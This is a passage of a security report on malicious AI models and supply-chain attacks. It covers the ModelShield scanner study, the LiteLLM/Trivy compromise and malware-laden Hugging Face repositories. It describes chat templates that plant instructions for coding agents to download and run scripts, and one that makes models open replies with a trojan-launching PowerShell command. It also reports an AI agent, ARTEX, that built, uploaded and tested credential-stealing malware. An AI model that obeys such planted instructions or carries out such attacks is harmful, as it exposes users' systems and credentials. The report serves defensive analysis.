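2. It replaces the library's functions for loading and running models with wrappers. A wrapper does the same job as the original, but first records an identifier for the operation and the number of the thread (a single strand of a running program) that performs it.
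3. A probe inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, records each system call. It looks up the thread's number and attaches the identifier to the call.
4. If the thread starts another thread or program, the new one inherits the identifier. A command launched by the model thus remains linked to it.
5. A classifier compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of attack.

Each pattern is a sequence of actions. One pattern for stealing a password file matches only if the model opens the file, reads it, connects to an outside server and sends data over that connection. It requires more than reading the file because ordinary software sometimes reads sensitive files too. The largest group, with 83 patterns, covers theft of information. Others cover remote control, ransomware, cryptocurrency mining and changes that let an attacker return later.

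Patterns, like lists of forbidden functions, can miss new kinds of attack. Ali and Case therefore used GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, to check the recorded calls of 10,000 models that ModelShield had cleared. It found one more malicious model, which they used to write the 195th pattern. It also confidently labelled a harmless model malicious, so a person has to check its suggestions.

### What ModelShield caught and missed

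Ali and Case compared ModelShield with other tools in three tests. The first used the 336 models from the PickleBall evaluation. The second used 29 evasion variants from published research, each hiding an attack from scanners in a different way. In the third, they scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and Ali and Case ran four other scanners on those 41.

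| Tool | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models flagged (of 252) | Evasion variants caught (of 29) | ModelShield's finds caught (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 9 | 12 (29%) |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 14 | 23 (56%) |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 18 | 33 (80%) |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 19 | 38 (93%) |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 29 | 41 |

ModelAudit, like the other three, inspects files without running them.

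In the PickleBall test, ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 malicious models. Of these, 23 ran without doing anything that ModelShield counts as harmful (16 only printed text), four were broken and one was mislabelled. The remaining nine are more worrying. Four were written for Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux. The other five needed packages that the test computer lacked, and ModelShield caught them once the researchers had installed those packages.

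Ali and Case stress that ModelShield recognized every attack it observed. That is a fair description of the classifier, but ModelShield does not protect a Windows user who loads one of the four models.

Of the 29 evasion variants, 15 substitute one function for another, 10 hide the pickle data in different kinds of file and four misuse TensorFlow's own operations. ModelShield caught all of them, which is good evidence that disguising a file does little to evade a scanner that monitors behaviour. But the researchers had made 25 of the variants try to read a private key so that ModelShield would have some behaviour to detect. An attack that stayed dormant during the scan would be a harder test.

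The last column of the table needs more caution because it covers only the 41 models that ModelShield detected. ModelShield's own score therefore had to be perfect, and the authors were evaluating their own tool. The sample is also unfavourable to the other scanners. At least 31 of the 41 models have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and many of these names mention PickleScan or ModelScan. Their uploaders were apparently demonstrating ways around those scanners. ModelScan's 29% shows that it has real gaps, but it doesn't mean that ModelScan misses 71% of the attacks that ordinary users encounter.

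Three accounts uploaded 19 of the 41 models, and 35 had no recorded downloads when ModelShield found them. Hugging Face's own scanning had fully flagged six and partly flagged one. If malicious models were as common on ModelScope and Kaggle as on Hugging Face, the scan should have found about 16 there. It found none, which suggests that researchers do their testing mainly on Hugging Face.

Ali and Case regard two of the 41 as real malware. One was posted as a version of Qwen2, an open language model, and gave an outside server control of the computer that loaded it. It had been online for three days, with 108 downloads, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. A user could have noticed the problem from the weights file, which was about 10 kilobytes instead of the expected 300 megabytes. The other collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. It had no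 recorded downloads, and Hugging Face had already flagged it. Both opened real connections to outside servers, but they may have started as somebody's experiment, since each has "test" in the name of its account or repository.

The researchers ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the models to look for attacks that ModelShield had missed, and checked every alarm by hand. They confirmed eight malicious models, five of which ModelShield had detected. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading library before their code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing with it. The total of 41 is therefore probably too low, but eight models are too few to estimate by how much.

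ModelShield takes 12.3 seconds to scan a typical model, compared with 2.3 seconds for ModelScan and less than a tenth of a second for PickleScan. One copy can process about 4,900 models a day. At that rate, it would need more than a year to scan the roughly 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face, so a hub would have to run many copies or use the tool only on new uploads.

### Few real attacks among many alarms

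Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms. The 41 that ModelShield found make up 0.039% of the 105,000 models from Hugging Face. Suppose that another scanner caught all 41 but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. This 1% is an assumption chosen for the example. The calculation is then:

- harmless models: 105,000 − 41 = 104,959
- false alarms: 1% of 104,959, or about 1,050
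- all alarms: 1,050 + 41 = 1,091
- real attacks among the alarms: 41 ÷ 1,091, or 3.8%

A reviewer would have to examine about 27 flagged models to find one attack. Most of the attacks found here were researchers' demonstrations, so finding a real one would take far longer. Reviewers who keep finding nothing may start to ignore the alarms.

The figure was even lower in the check of 10,000 models, where the other scanners together flagged 565 models, of which only the eight (1.4%) were malicious.

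Scores from test collections can hide this problem because such collections contain a far higher share of malicious models than a hub does. Nearly one model in eleven in DITTO's collection is malicious, so with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, about 93% of its alarms on that collection are real. If the same rate applied to the 105,000 Hugging Face models, DITTO would raise about 735 false alarms, and only about 5% of its alarms would be real even if it caught all 41 malicious ones. The actual share should be higher, since DITTO scans only pickle files and would skip many harmless models. But a hub can't estimate from the test score alone how much work the alarms would create.

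ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models, but the test was too small to rule out a false-alarm rate that would matter at the scale of a hub. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of harmless models would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of the 252. Ruling out such a rate would take a test with thousands of harmless models.

Ali and Case recommend combining scanners that read files with scanners that run them, because reading a file can reveal code that never executes during a test. To reduce the number of alarms, a hub could also run ModelShield only on the models that faster scanners flag. In the sample of 10,000, this would have cut the alarms from 565 to about five, but the hub would have missed the three malicious models that ModelShield did not detect.

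### Where flagged models end up

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) examines how developers use models that a scanner has flagged, because a malicious model can do harm only if someone loads it. The study started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database listed as unsafe in January 2026, and searched for their names in code on GitHub and in Hugging Face's records.

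| Where the models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Models derived by further training | 136 | 419 derived models |
| Apps hosted on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 apps |

Nguyen and colleagues call all 16,977 models vulnerable solely because the database had flagged them. Some of the flags are probably false alarms, given how often other scanners are wrong. A mention in code also doesn't prove that anyone uses the model for real work. The most frequently mentioned model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests.

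The most widely used model in the database, apart from those made for testing, is `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, which classifies text by sentiment. It is listed because its pickle file could run code. It has more than 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 apps. Other developers have trained 24 models from it, and only four of those have switched to safetensors.

Of the 419 derived models, 43 (about one in ten) were themselves flagged. This doesn't necessarily mean that malicious code spread from parent to child. Such code can run when a developer loads the parent for further training, but saving the result normally writes a new file without it. However, an attacker who gained control of the developer's computer could tamper with the new file too. The child often keeps the parent's format, so users must trust another pickle file.

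The researchers also searched for recurring code patterns in 1,156 Python files that use flagged models. They found no pattern in which a developer verified where a model came from or checked its files before loading it. Some developers had even set `trust_remote_code=True`. The finding is plausible but somewhat overstated. The researchers had removed most text values from their representation of the code before searching it, so they would probably have missed a developer who pinned a model by its hash. Developers may also scan models in a separate step that doesn't appear in these files.

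### Why the counts differ

Published counts of malicious models range from a handful to thousands, and it is tempting to read a trend into them.

| Count | Models or files examined | What counted | Number found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug | 705,991 models on Hugging Face, July 2024 | Malicious code in the file | 91 | 0.013% |
| ModelShield | 105,000 new models on Hugging Face, spring 2026 | Harmful actions during a test run | 41 | 0.039% |
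| Hugging Face's labels, collected by Qin and colleagues | 8,859 pickle files in popular repositories, 2025–26 | The label "unsafe" | 21 | 0.24% |
| Protect AI's database, used by Nguyen and colleagues | Over a million repositories on Hugging Face, to January 2026 | Any of several threats | 16,977 | About 1% |

The share found by ModelShield is three times that found by MalHug, but the scans differ too much to show that attacks became three times as common. MalHug examined models of all ages, while ModelShield examined recent uploads, some of which Hugging Face or their owners later removed. MalHug's total also includes 133,058 repositories without any model files. The tools also differ in what they can detect, since MalHug can find code that never runs and ModelShield can find an attack whose code looks innocent. Düzgün's count of five repositories concerned GGUF files, which neither tool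 checked for altered chat templates.

Hugging Face labelled the 21 files "unsafe" on the basis of its scans, but Qin and colleagues treated all of them as harmless in their own test. The share of malicious files in that sample is therefore either 0.24% or zero, depending on whose definition one accepts.

The choice of sample can also determine how good a scanner appears. PickleScan wrongly flagged none of 2,025 harmless models in the test by Nambiar and colleagues, 16 of 252 (6%) in the test by Ali and Case, and 177 of 706 (25%) in the test by Qin and colleagues. Nambiar and colleagues had excluded models that Hugging Face flagged. Hugging Face uses PickleScan, so this probably removed most of the scanner's false alarms. The sample of Qin and colleagues appears to consist of 685 files for which Hugging Face had no scan result and 21 that it had labelled unsafe, which made a high rate of false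 alarms more likely. Neither 0% nor 25% is a good estimate for an ordinary model.

The 2024 study by Casey and colleagues has a similar limitation. It reports a 2% margin of error for its 4,023 repositories, but that margin assumes a random sample, and the study used the most downloaded repositories. Popular models come disproportionately from well-known publishers, so the results are weak evidence about the obscure uploads where ModelShield found its malware.

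Scanners can give different results for the same model. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, the documentation for the commercial scanner Xray, warns that Xray and Hugging Face can each flag models that the other does not. A user who sees a clean result should therefore check which scanner produced it and whether that scanner covers the model's format.

Scans are easier to compare when they use the same tool on the same hub. Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until 19 August 2026, scanned 224,164 models and found another 105 malicious ones. They again classed only two as real malware. ModelShield detected one of these within an hour of its upload, by which time the model had 126 downloads.

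## Incident reports: compromised packages and build systems

A scan can count malicious files, but it rarely reveals how an attacker distributed them. For an incident report, investigators start from a known attack and work backwards through logs, accounts and surviving files. They can often establish how the attack worked and in what order things happened. Because undetected attacks go unreported, incident reports can't show how common such attacks are.

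The best-documented case involving AI software began on 19 March 2026 with Trivy, a free program that checks other software for known vulnerabilities. Within eight days, the same attackers had also put malicious code into two Python packages, LiteLLM and telnyx. LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to the models of many companies, so it often runs alongside valuable access keys. The malicious versions were releases of the real projects, not lookalike packages, and arrived the same way as any other update.

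### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, had already lost an access token in late February. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis by the security company SOCRadar, relays Aqua's account that an automated agent took the token by exploiting a badly configured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and the intruder may have seen the new ones.

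On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP used the access that remained. According to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the group redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, a ready-made step for running Trivy in GitHub's build system. A tag is a label for one saved state of the code, and anyone with sufficient rights can move it to another. Projects that requested their usual version therefore received the attackers' code. The group also published a malicious Trivy release, 0.69.4, which Trivy's own release process distributed to the usual download sites.

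LiteLLM's developers ran the scanner Trivy in their build system, the machines that test each change and publish new versions. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, names three causes of the incident: the build fetched Trivy without specifying an exact version, all build steps shared one environment, and the credentials for publishing LiteLLM were permanently stored there. Trivy could therefore read the credentials for PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, even though it needed no publishing rights.

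LiteLLM's builds ran on CircleCI rather than GitHub's build system, and SOCRadar says the builds installed Trivy through the operating system's package manager. So they probably received the malicious release rather than the redirected tags.

LiteLLM 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI on 24 March at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the attackers bypassed the project's build system and uploaded the files directly. Other accounts say that the build system published them, but this is less convincing. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by FutureSearch, a company that used LiteLLM, notes that the project's GitHub repository had no release matching 1.82.8. LiteLLM's developers later compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the source code, and all of them matched.

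On 27 March the attackers then published two malicious versions of telnyx, a library for a telephone service. These versions downloaded a sound file with further code hidden in it. Datadog found that this code encrypted stolen data with the same public key as the LiteLLM malware, which is strong evidence that one group was behind both. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces both compromises to a token exposed through Trivy. Between 19 and 24 March the group had also used stolen credentials to infect dozens of npm packages and several tools from the security company Checkmarx.

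### Why version 1.82.8 needed no import

A Python program normally runs a package's code only after importing the package. In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the proxy server file, so a program that never imported that file was safe.

Version 1.82.8 kept this code and added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads the `.pth` files among its installed packages every time it starts. These files usually list extra folders to search for packages, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. The attackers' code therefore ran whenever any Python program started in that environment, whether or not it used LiteLLM.

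The code would normally have run when the next Python process started. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* claims that it ran during installation, because the installer pip is also a Python program, but pip has already started by the time the new file arrives. On a build machine, the next Python process often starts within seconds. Some copies may never have run, though, so the timing matters for counting victims.

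The malware collected SSH keys, database and cloud service passwords, command history, cryptocurrency wallets and environment variables, where developers often keep their keys for AI services. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) lists 31 files and folders that it searched for in a user's home directory. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, a lookalike of LiteLLM's own address.

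The malware also installed a background service that repeatedly contacted the attackers for more programs to run. If it found credentials for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, it tried to spread to every machine in the cluster. Uninstalling LiteLLM removed neither the background service nor the attackers' copies of the passwords. Datadog advised replacing every credential that the affected process could have reached.

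### How a bug exposed the theft

FutureSearch installed the malicious version unintentionally, through a plugin in Cursor, a code editor. The plugin depended on LiteLLM, and the installer fetched the newest release. The malware then started a second Python process, which read the same `.pth` file and started a third. The processes multiplied until the computer crashed.

*My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how Callum McMahon investigated the attack with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which confirmed the malicious code in a fresh download inside an isolated container. McMahon then reported it to PyPI. Meanwhile, hundreds of bots flooded the public GitHub discussion, and someone using the repository owner's account closed it.

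Without the crash, the theft could have continued for much longer. The same attack by a more careful programmer might never have been reported, so the known cases probably overrepresent clumsy or noisy malware.

### Time online and downloads

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, FutureSearch says 46 minutes, and PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload, citing NHS England, part of Britain's health service.

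PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because its staff handled the reports and the quarantine. PyPI says it received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so no earlier than 11:58. FutureSearch puts the quarantine at 11:25, before that report. A company that searched its logs for only the first 40 minutes after the upload could have missed an infection. LiteLLM recommends checking until 16:00.

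The download counts differ for the same reason. FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads in a 46-minute period, while PyPI counted over 119,000 in its longer period. These are roughly 1,000 and 780 downloads a minute, respectively, so the two counts are compatible.

PyPI also used its count to estimate how many installations automatically take the newest version:

- normal rate for all versions: 15 to 20 million a week, or about 1,700 a minute
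- rate for the malicious versions: 119,000 ÷ 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute
- share: 780 ÷ 1,700, or about 46%

PyPI gives this as 40 to 50%. It is a rough estimate, because the normal rate varies with the hour and day.

Neither download count measures the number of victims. As with Transformers, automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Mirrors and security scanners also download packages without running them. Anyone who installed 1.82.7 but never imported the proxy server was unaffected.

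Many users may not have known they had LiteLLM installed. FutureSearch identified 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on it directly, of which 2,054 (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. Most of them specified only a minimum version. PyPI's lower share is consistent with this, since a developer can install a package with loose requirements and still fix the exact versions in her own project.

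### What the stolen data can prove

In August 2026 security companies published analyses of data that the attackers had apparently collected. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that one of them, CloudSEK, counted more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. The 434,000 are almost certainly files rather than pipelines. According to The CyberSec Guru, another company, Hudson Rock, examined an archive of 433,909 files, of which 118,829 were data captured from build machines. Hudson Rock linked them to 2,488 company domains.

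The headline also attributes most of the damage to the wrong package. SOCRadar examined 2,188 organisations in the data and found that 2,085 of them (95%) had lost data before the malicious LiteLLM versions came out on 24 March. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers published the malicious Trivy build. Data from the other 103 organisations first appears on the day of the LiteLLM attack. Some of the 2,085 may have been hit by both attacks, but the data doesn't support attributing 2,500 cases to LiteLLM.

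The secrets counted in *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (Kurmi, 2026) are passwords and keys. Comparitech's earlier *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* mentioned about 500,000 stolen credentials without giving a source. Even analysts of the same CloudSEK data disagree on how many organisations to attribute to each platform. Kurmi attributes 1,064 to the build platform GitLab and 618 to GitHub, while SOCRadar, which found a platform for only about half of its records, attributes 462 to GitLab and 496 to GitHub. Given these discrepancies, the totals are better read as orders of magnitude.

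CloudSEK calls its figures "reconstructed exposure" and warns that they don't prove a successful break-in at every organisation listed. A captured file shows that data left a machine, but investigators still have to check whether the attackers used it. SOCRadar cites two cases in which the attackers or their customers used stolen data. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer emergency team, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack had led to the compromise of a European Commission cloud account and the theft of about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. The security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials stolen by TeamPCP.

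Some of the credentials still worked nearly five months after they were stolen, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*, so more cases may follow.

CloudSEK presents the campaign as an attack on AI infrastructure, but Trend Micro, another security company, says the attackers did not specifically target AI infrastructure. Kurmi's figures fit Trend Micro's view better. Only 157 of his 2,186 organisations (7%) lost keys for OpenAI's services, while 999 lost a common type of general-purpose login token. LiteLLM was valuable to the attackers mainly because of what else was on the machines that ran it.

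### Two earlier cases

In December 2022, an attacker targeted the nightly version of PyTorch, a test version that its developers rebuild every day. It required a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers kept on their own server. The attacker didn't have to break into anything, only to register the same name on PyPI, because pip then chose the attacker's copy. From 25 to 30 December, Linux users who installed the nightly version with pip received a program that could upload SSH keys and other files. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and reserved a name on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

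The compromise of Ultralytics in December 2024, which PyPI analysed soon afterwards, was closer to the Trivy case. Ultralytics publishes software for the YOLO models. An attacker proposed a change to its code on GitHub from a branch whose name contained a command. The project's automated workflow executed the command, which let the attacker tamper with the build. Ultralytics' own release process then published versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. Days later, more malicious versions appeared, uploaded with an old PyPI token that the project had failed to revoke.

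In all these cases, installers accepted a new file because it had the expected name and a suitable version. Ultralytics, and later Trivy, also ran a workflow that outsiders could manipulate and left a credential working after the first break-in. PyPI now advises projects to avoid `pull_request_target`, the GitHub setting behind the February theft at Trivy, because it is so hard to use safely.

### What would have broken the chain

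The attackers needed tags they could move or releases that others would install without checking, a publishing token that stayed valid, and users who upgraded automatically. Pinning by hash removes the first of these conditions, short-lived publishing credentials remove the second, and a delay before upgrading removes the third.

| Measure | Malicious Trivy in LiteLLM's build | Stolen PyPI token | Malicious LiteLLM on users' machines |
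|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning by hash | Blocked | Not stolen, because Trivy stays clean | Blocked for existing pins |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Not blocked | No lasting token to steal | Not blocked once published |
| Three-day delay before upgrading | Probably blocked | Probably not stolen | Blocked |

Pinning dependencies to exact versions would have been the most effective defense. A project that requested trivy-action by the hash of a particular commit would have kept the old code when the tag moved. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run package of the program, escaped the attack because its developers had pinned its dependencies.

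Pinning LiteLLM to an earlier version was enough to avoid the malware, because the attackers published it under new version numbers. Pinning a version number would not have helped against Trivy's redirected tags, which kept their old numbers. PyPI therefore recommends a lock file, which records the hash of every package, and warns that the common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions. But a lock file created while LiteLLM 1.82.8 was online would have pinned the malware, and a library author's lock file doesn't protect the people who install the library.

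Instead of a permanent publishing token, a project can use PyPI's Trusted Publishing, in which the registry recognises a particular build workflow and issues it a token that expires quickly. FutureSearch says this would have prevented the attack on LiteLLM. That is likely but not certain, because Trivy ran in the same environment as the publishing step, and malware there might have used a short-lived token before it expired. LiteLLM's developers have since begun to separate Trivy from publishing, and both LiteLLM and telnyx have adopted Trusted Publishing.

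An attacker who controls a project's release workflow can publish a malicious package that passes the standard checks. VPN Central's *TeamPCP Hackers Abuse CI/CD Pipelines to Steal Developer and Cloud Credentials* describes an attack on the package elementary-data in which the intruders used the project's own release process to publish their version. Trend Micro reports that a malicious package in TeamPCP's campaign passed every standard PyPI check because the project had built it. Requiring a valid signature or record of origin would not have stopped it either.

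Waiting before installing new releases is the easiest measure for users to adopt. PyPI suggests a setting that makes installers ignore any version less than three days old. PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM versions after about two and a half hours and the telnyx versions after 3 hours and 42 minutes, so even a one-day delay would have kept users from installing them. But the setting applies only to Python packages, so LiteLLM's build would have needed a similar rule for Trivy. A delay also works only if someone detects the malware in the meantime. Researchers scan new PyPI packages, but a user with no delay discovered this attack.

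### The cost of staying on an old version

Pinning versions and delaying updates hold back fixes as well as malware. A team that had pinned Transformers to a version before 5.3.0 would have stayed exposed to the configuration-file flaw until somebody changed the pin. After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers advised users to pin 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release once it had been verified. In June, according to SOCRadar, researchers reported an unrelated flaw in LiteLLM that let attackers skip the login and run commands. Anyone still on a pinned version had to learn of the flaw and choose a fixed release by hand.

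PyPI recommends combining a delay on new releases with a tool that watches for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that propose upgrades automatically, skip the delay for security fixes by default, and a user can also override it for a single installation. If a project checks packages by hash, someone has to approve each new file and record its hash, and for an urgent fix they have to decide within hours whether to trust a release that few others have tried.

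## Incident reports: fake, altered and taken-over model repositories

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM had to steal a token before they could publish under a name that users trusted. On a model hub, anyone can open an account and upload a model, so an attacker can start without breaking into anything. Attracting users is harder, and attackers in the known cases mostly relied on appealing descriptions, borrowed names and inflated popularity to do it.

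### Two campaigns in GGUF files

Düzgün found the five malicious GGUF repositories by scanning 3,273,389 public repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. He published the results a day later on the site malspark. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), he extracted 572,184 chat templates and examined them without running any model. He also released a tool for such checks, gguf-radar. 黃 explains in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the tool can inspect the beginning and end of a file remotely, without downloading gigabytes of weights. If Düzgün scanned the repositories this way, that would explain how one person could cover the whole hub.

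The five models came from two accounts. Both advertised their models as "uncensored", meaning altered to answer requests the originals would refuse.

An account called Mir2k published two of the models, which had 1,488 and 458 downloads by 27 November. Each file contained a Windows trojan after the weights. The uploader had compressed the trojan in one file, which hid the byte patterns that would identify it as a program. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus products and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files while they were online. The trojan, named ollie, could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. It also mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

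Loaders never reach that part of the file, so Mir2k needed the user to start the trojan. On 26 November the account replaced both chat templates, and from then on the models began every reply with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line, that would unpack and start it. Mir2k replaced the templates again later that day. The first command looked for the model in one particular download folder, while the second searched all the user's folders, presumably because Mir2k had realised that many people keep their models elsewhere.

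The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model under different names, with 482 downloads in total. These files contained no hidden program. Their template inserted the fake instruction telling a coding agent to download and run a script when a user typed "What is", which almost any user will eventually do. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

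Pillar Security had warned Hugging Face about altered templates in June 2025, 17 months earlier. Safetensors would have prevented only part of the attack. The format leaves no room for extra data after the weights, but it does not protect the template, according to a Spectrum Security analysis that 黃 cites.

### A repository that changed after its release

Reports give different dates for Mir2k's upload of the two models. ThreatRoundup says that the account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after expected but unreleased models. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a summary of an article by the Japanese site Gigazine, dates one model to 14 November and the other to 16 November. ThreatRoundup's date is more credible because its account of the upload is much more detailed. Someone may have mistaken the number of repositories for a day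 of the month, but that would not explain the 16 November date.

ThreatRoundup and HeadTopics both report that the trojan was in the files from the start and that only the templates were clean at first, whereas 黃 writes that the files were initially completely clean. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November therefore has the trojan on disk, but not the command that would start it. Deleting the file removes the trojan, and gguf-radar can also build a clean copy with the same weights.

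According to ThreatRoundup's dates, the models were online with harmless templates for four days. A cautious user who read a template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it, but the next day the repository had a different one. Düzgün happened to scan the hub on the day of the change. A day earlier, only the extra data after the weights could have exposed the two models.

A review therefore applies only to the version reviewed, and pinning keeps a user on that version. ThreatRoundup also suggests supplying a reviewed template separately when starting the model, so that the program ignores the template in the model file.

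Pinning does not help if a file in the repository fetches its instructions from elsewhere. HiddenLayer found that the script in the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter downloaded a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. The attacker could replace that command without changing the repository or any file's hash, and a user who had pinned the repository would still have received the new malware.

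### A download is not an infection

The title of Düzgün's post refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but that figure is the number of downloads. A Mir2k model could infect a computer only if the user had a version from 26 November or later, ran it on Windows and pasted the command into PowerShell. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) states that just chatting with a Mir2k model does not infect the computer. For the timdedid models, infection required a coding agent with permission to run PowerShell commands and a model that followed the fake instruction.

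None of these reports gives the number of infected computers, but it was probably far below the 2,428 downloads. Mir2k's models account for 1,946 of those downloads, and by 27 November the dangerous templates had been online for only about a day. According to 黃, the total rose to 2,807 before Hugging Face finished removing the repositories on 29 November. The additional 379 downloads came after Düzgün published his warning, and some were probably by other researchers who wanted to examine the files.

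Journalists made the same mistake of counting downloads as infections, on a larger scale, with the fake Privacy Filter. In *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, Fadilpašić reported malware on "more than 240,000 computers" based on about 244,000 downloads. But a download did not necessarily infect a computer, because users had to start the script themselves and the malware worked only on Windows.

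HiddenLayer also considers the download count almost certainly inflated. It found that 657 of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. This is strong evidence that the likes were fake. The evidence about the downloads is less direct, since HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of them, but someone who fakes likes has the same reason to fake downloads.

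A low download count can also be misleading, because a single download can do great damage if it reaches a company server that holds credentials for many other systems.

### An AI agent that stole its own passwords

JFrog reported an attack aimed at such servers, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the findings in detail. On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published a model named `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, after Meta's Llama models. Its files contained a credential-stealing program instead of working weights.

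The attacker had prepared three ways to start the program:

- The configuration file directed Transformers to the attacker's Python code, which ran if the user had set `trust_remote_code=True`.
- Two pickle files contained the same program.
- The chat template tried to break out of the sandbox in which Transformers processes templates.

An up-to-date installation would have stopped two of these. PyTorch has refused such pickle files by default since version 2.6, and the sandbox in Transformers prevents the template from running commands. But some model servers process templates without a sandbox, and the template could have run commands there.

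The program collected passwords and keys from the server's environment variables, along with any Kubernetes access token. It then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. This is harder to notice than a connection to an unknown address, because a server that loads models contacts Hugging Face anyway. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads.

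Fourteen seconds after the release, the program ran for the first time, on the machine that had created it, evidently as a test. It sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. From this material JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, a system for carrying out attacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog also found from the data that the agent was operating a phishing server, but it has not identified the person who directed the agent.

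The account then published nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how loading software would handle them. Five hours after the Llama imitation, it released `mistral-7b-utterance` under a new account name, with no weights and a reliance on custom code. Hugging Face displayed no warning, probably because the repository contained no pickle file for its scanners to flag. The program searched for folders and settings that suggest it was targeting a particular company's model servers.

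The lack of a warning can also mean that a scan has not finished. halaali198 (2026), in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, reports that some of Hugging Face's scanners still had the fake Qwen2 model in their queue three days after its upload.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories on the day they appeared. Two were meant to receive stolen data, and both were empty. That is better evidence that no data was stolen than a low download count would be, because a successful theft would have left a file on Hugging Face. JFrog knows of no victims apart from the agent itself.

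### Look-alike names

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, as in `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. Account names are unique, but any account can call its model `privacy-filter`, so a user who wants OpenAI's model has to check the account name.

The fake Privacy Filter's page linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The one notable difference HiddenLayer found from the original was that the copy told users to download the whole repository and start a script. Anyone comparing the two pages could have noticed this, but a user who had found only the copy had no reason to look for another page.

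HiddenLayer traced the same method to an account called anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories on 24 April 2026, about two weeks before the discovery. The repositories had names that alluded to Qwen, DeepSeek and other well-known models. Their script was nearly identical and fetched its commands from the same address. Some of the accounts that had liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed anthfu.

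Mir2k instead named its empty repositories after models that had not yet been released, so the account could appear in searches before the real publisher did. Until the release, users had no original to compare them with.

Some attackers use Hugging Face to spread malware without uploading a model. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign that JFrog uncovered, mostly from 29 and 30 November 2026. The attackers created at least 3,501 Spaces, which are pages for hosting small apps, and 201 model repositories, some of them empty. The Spaces advertised tools for the game Roblox and sent visitors through GitHub to a fake download page, which asked them to paste a command into Windows. The command installed a program that stole passwords.

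A scanner for model files would find nothing in such a repository. The usual signs of a good reputation, such as account age and stars, would not have exposed it either. Most of the 175 accounts behind the Spaces were created the previous year, and the GitHub accounts had given one another about 340,000 stars, roughly 200 per repository. Hugging Face has disabled the Spaces.

### Taking over the name of a deleted account

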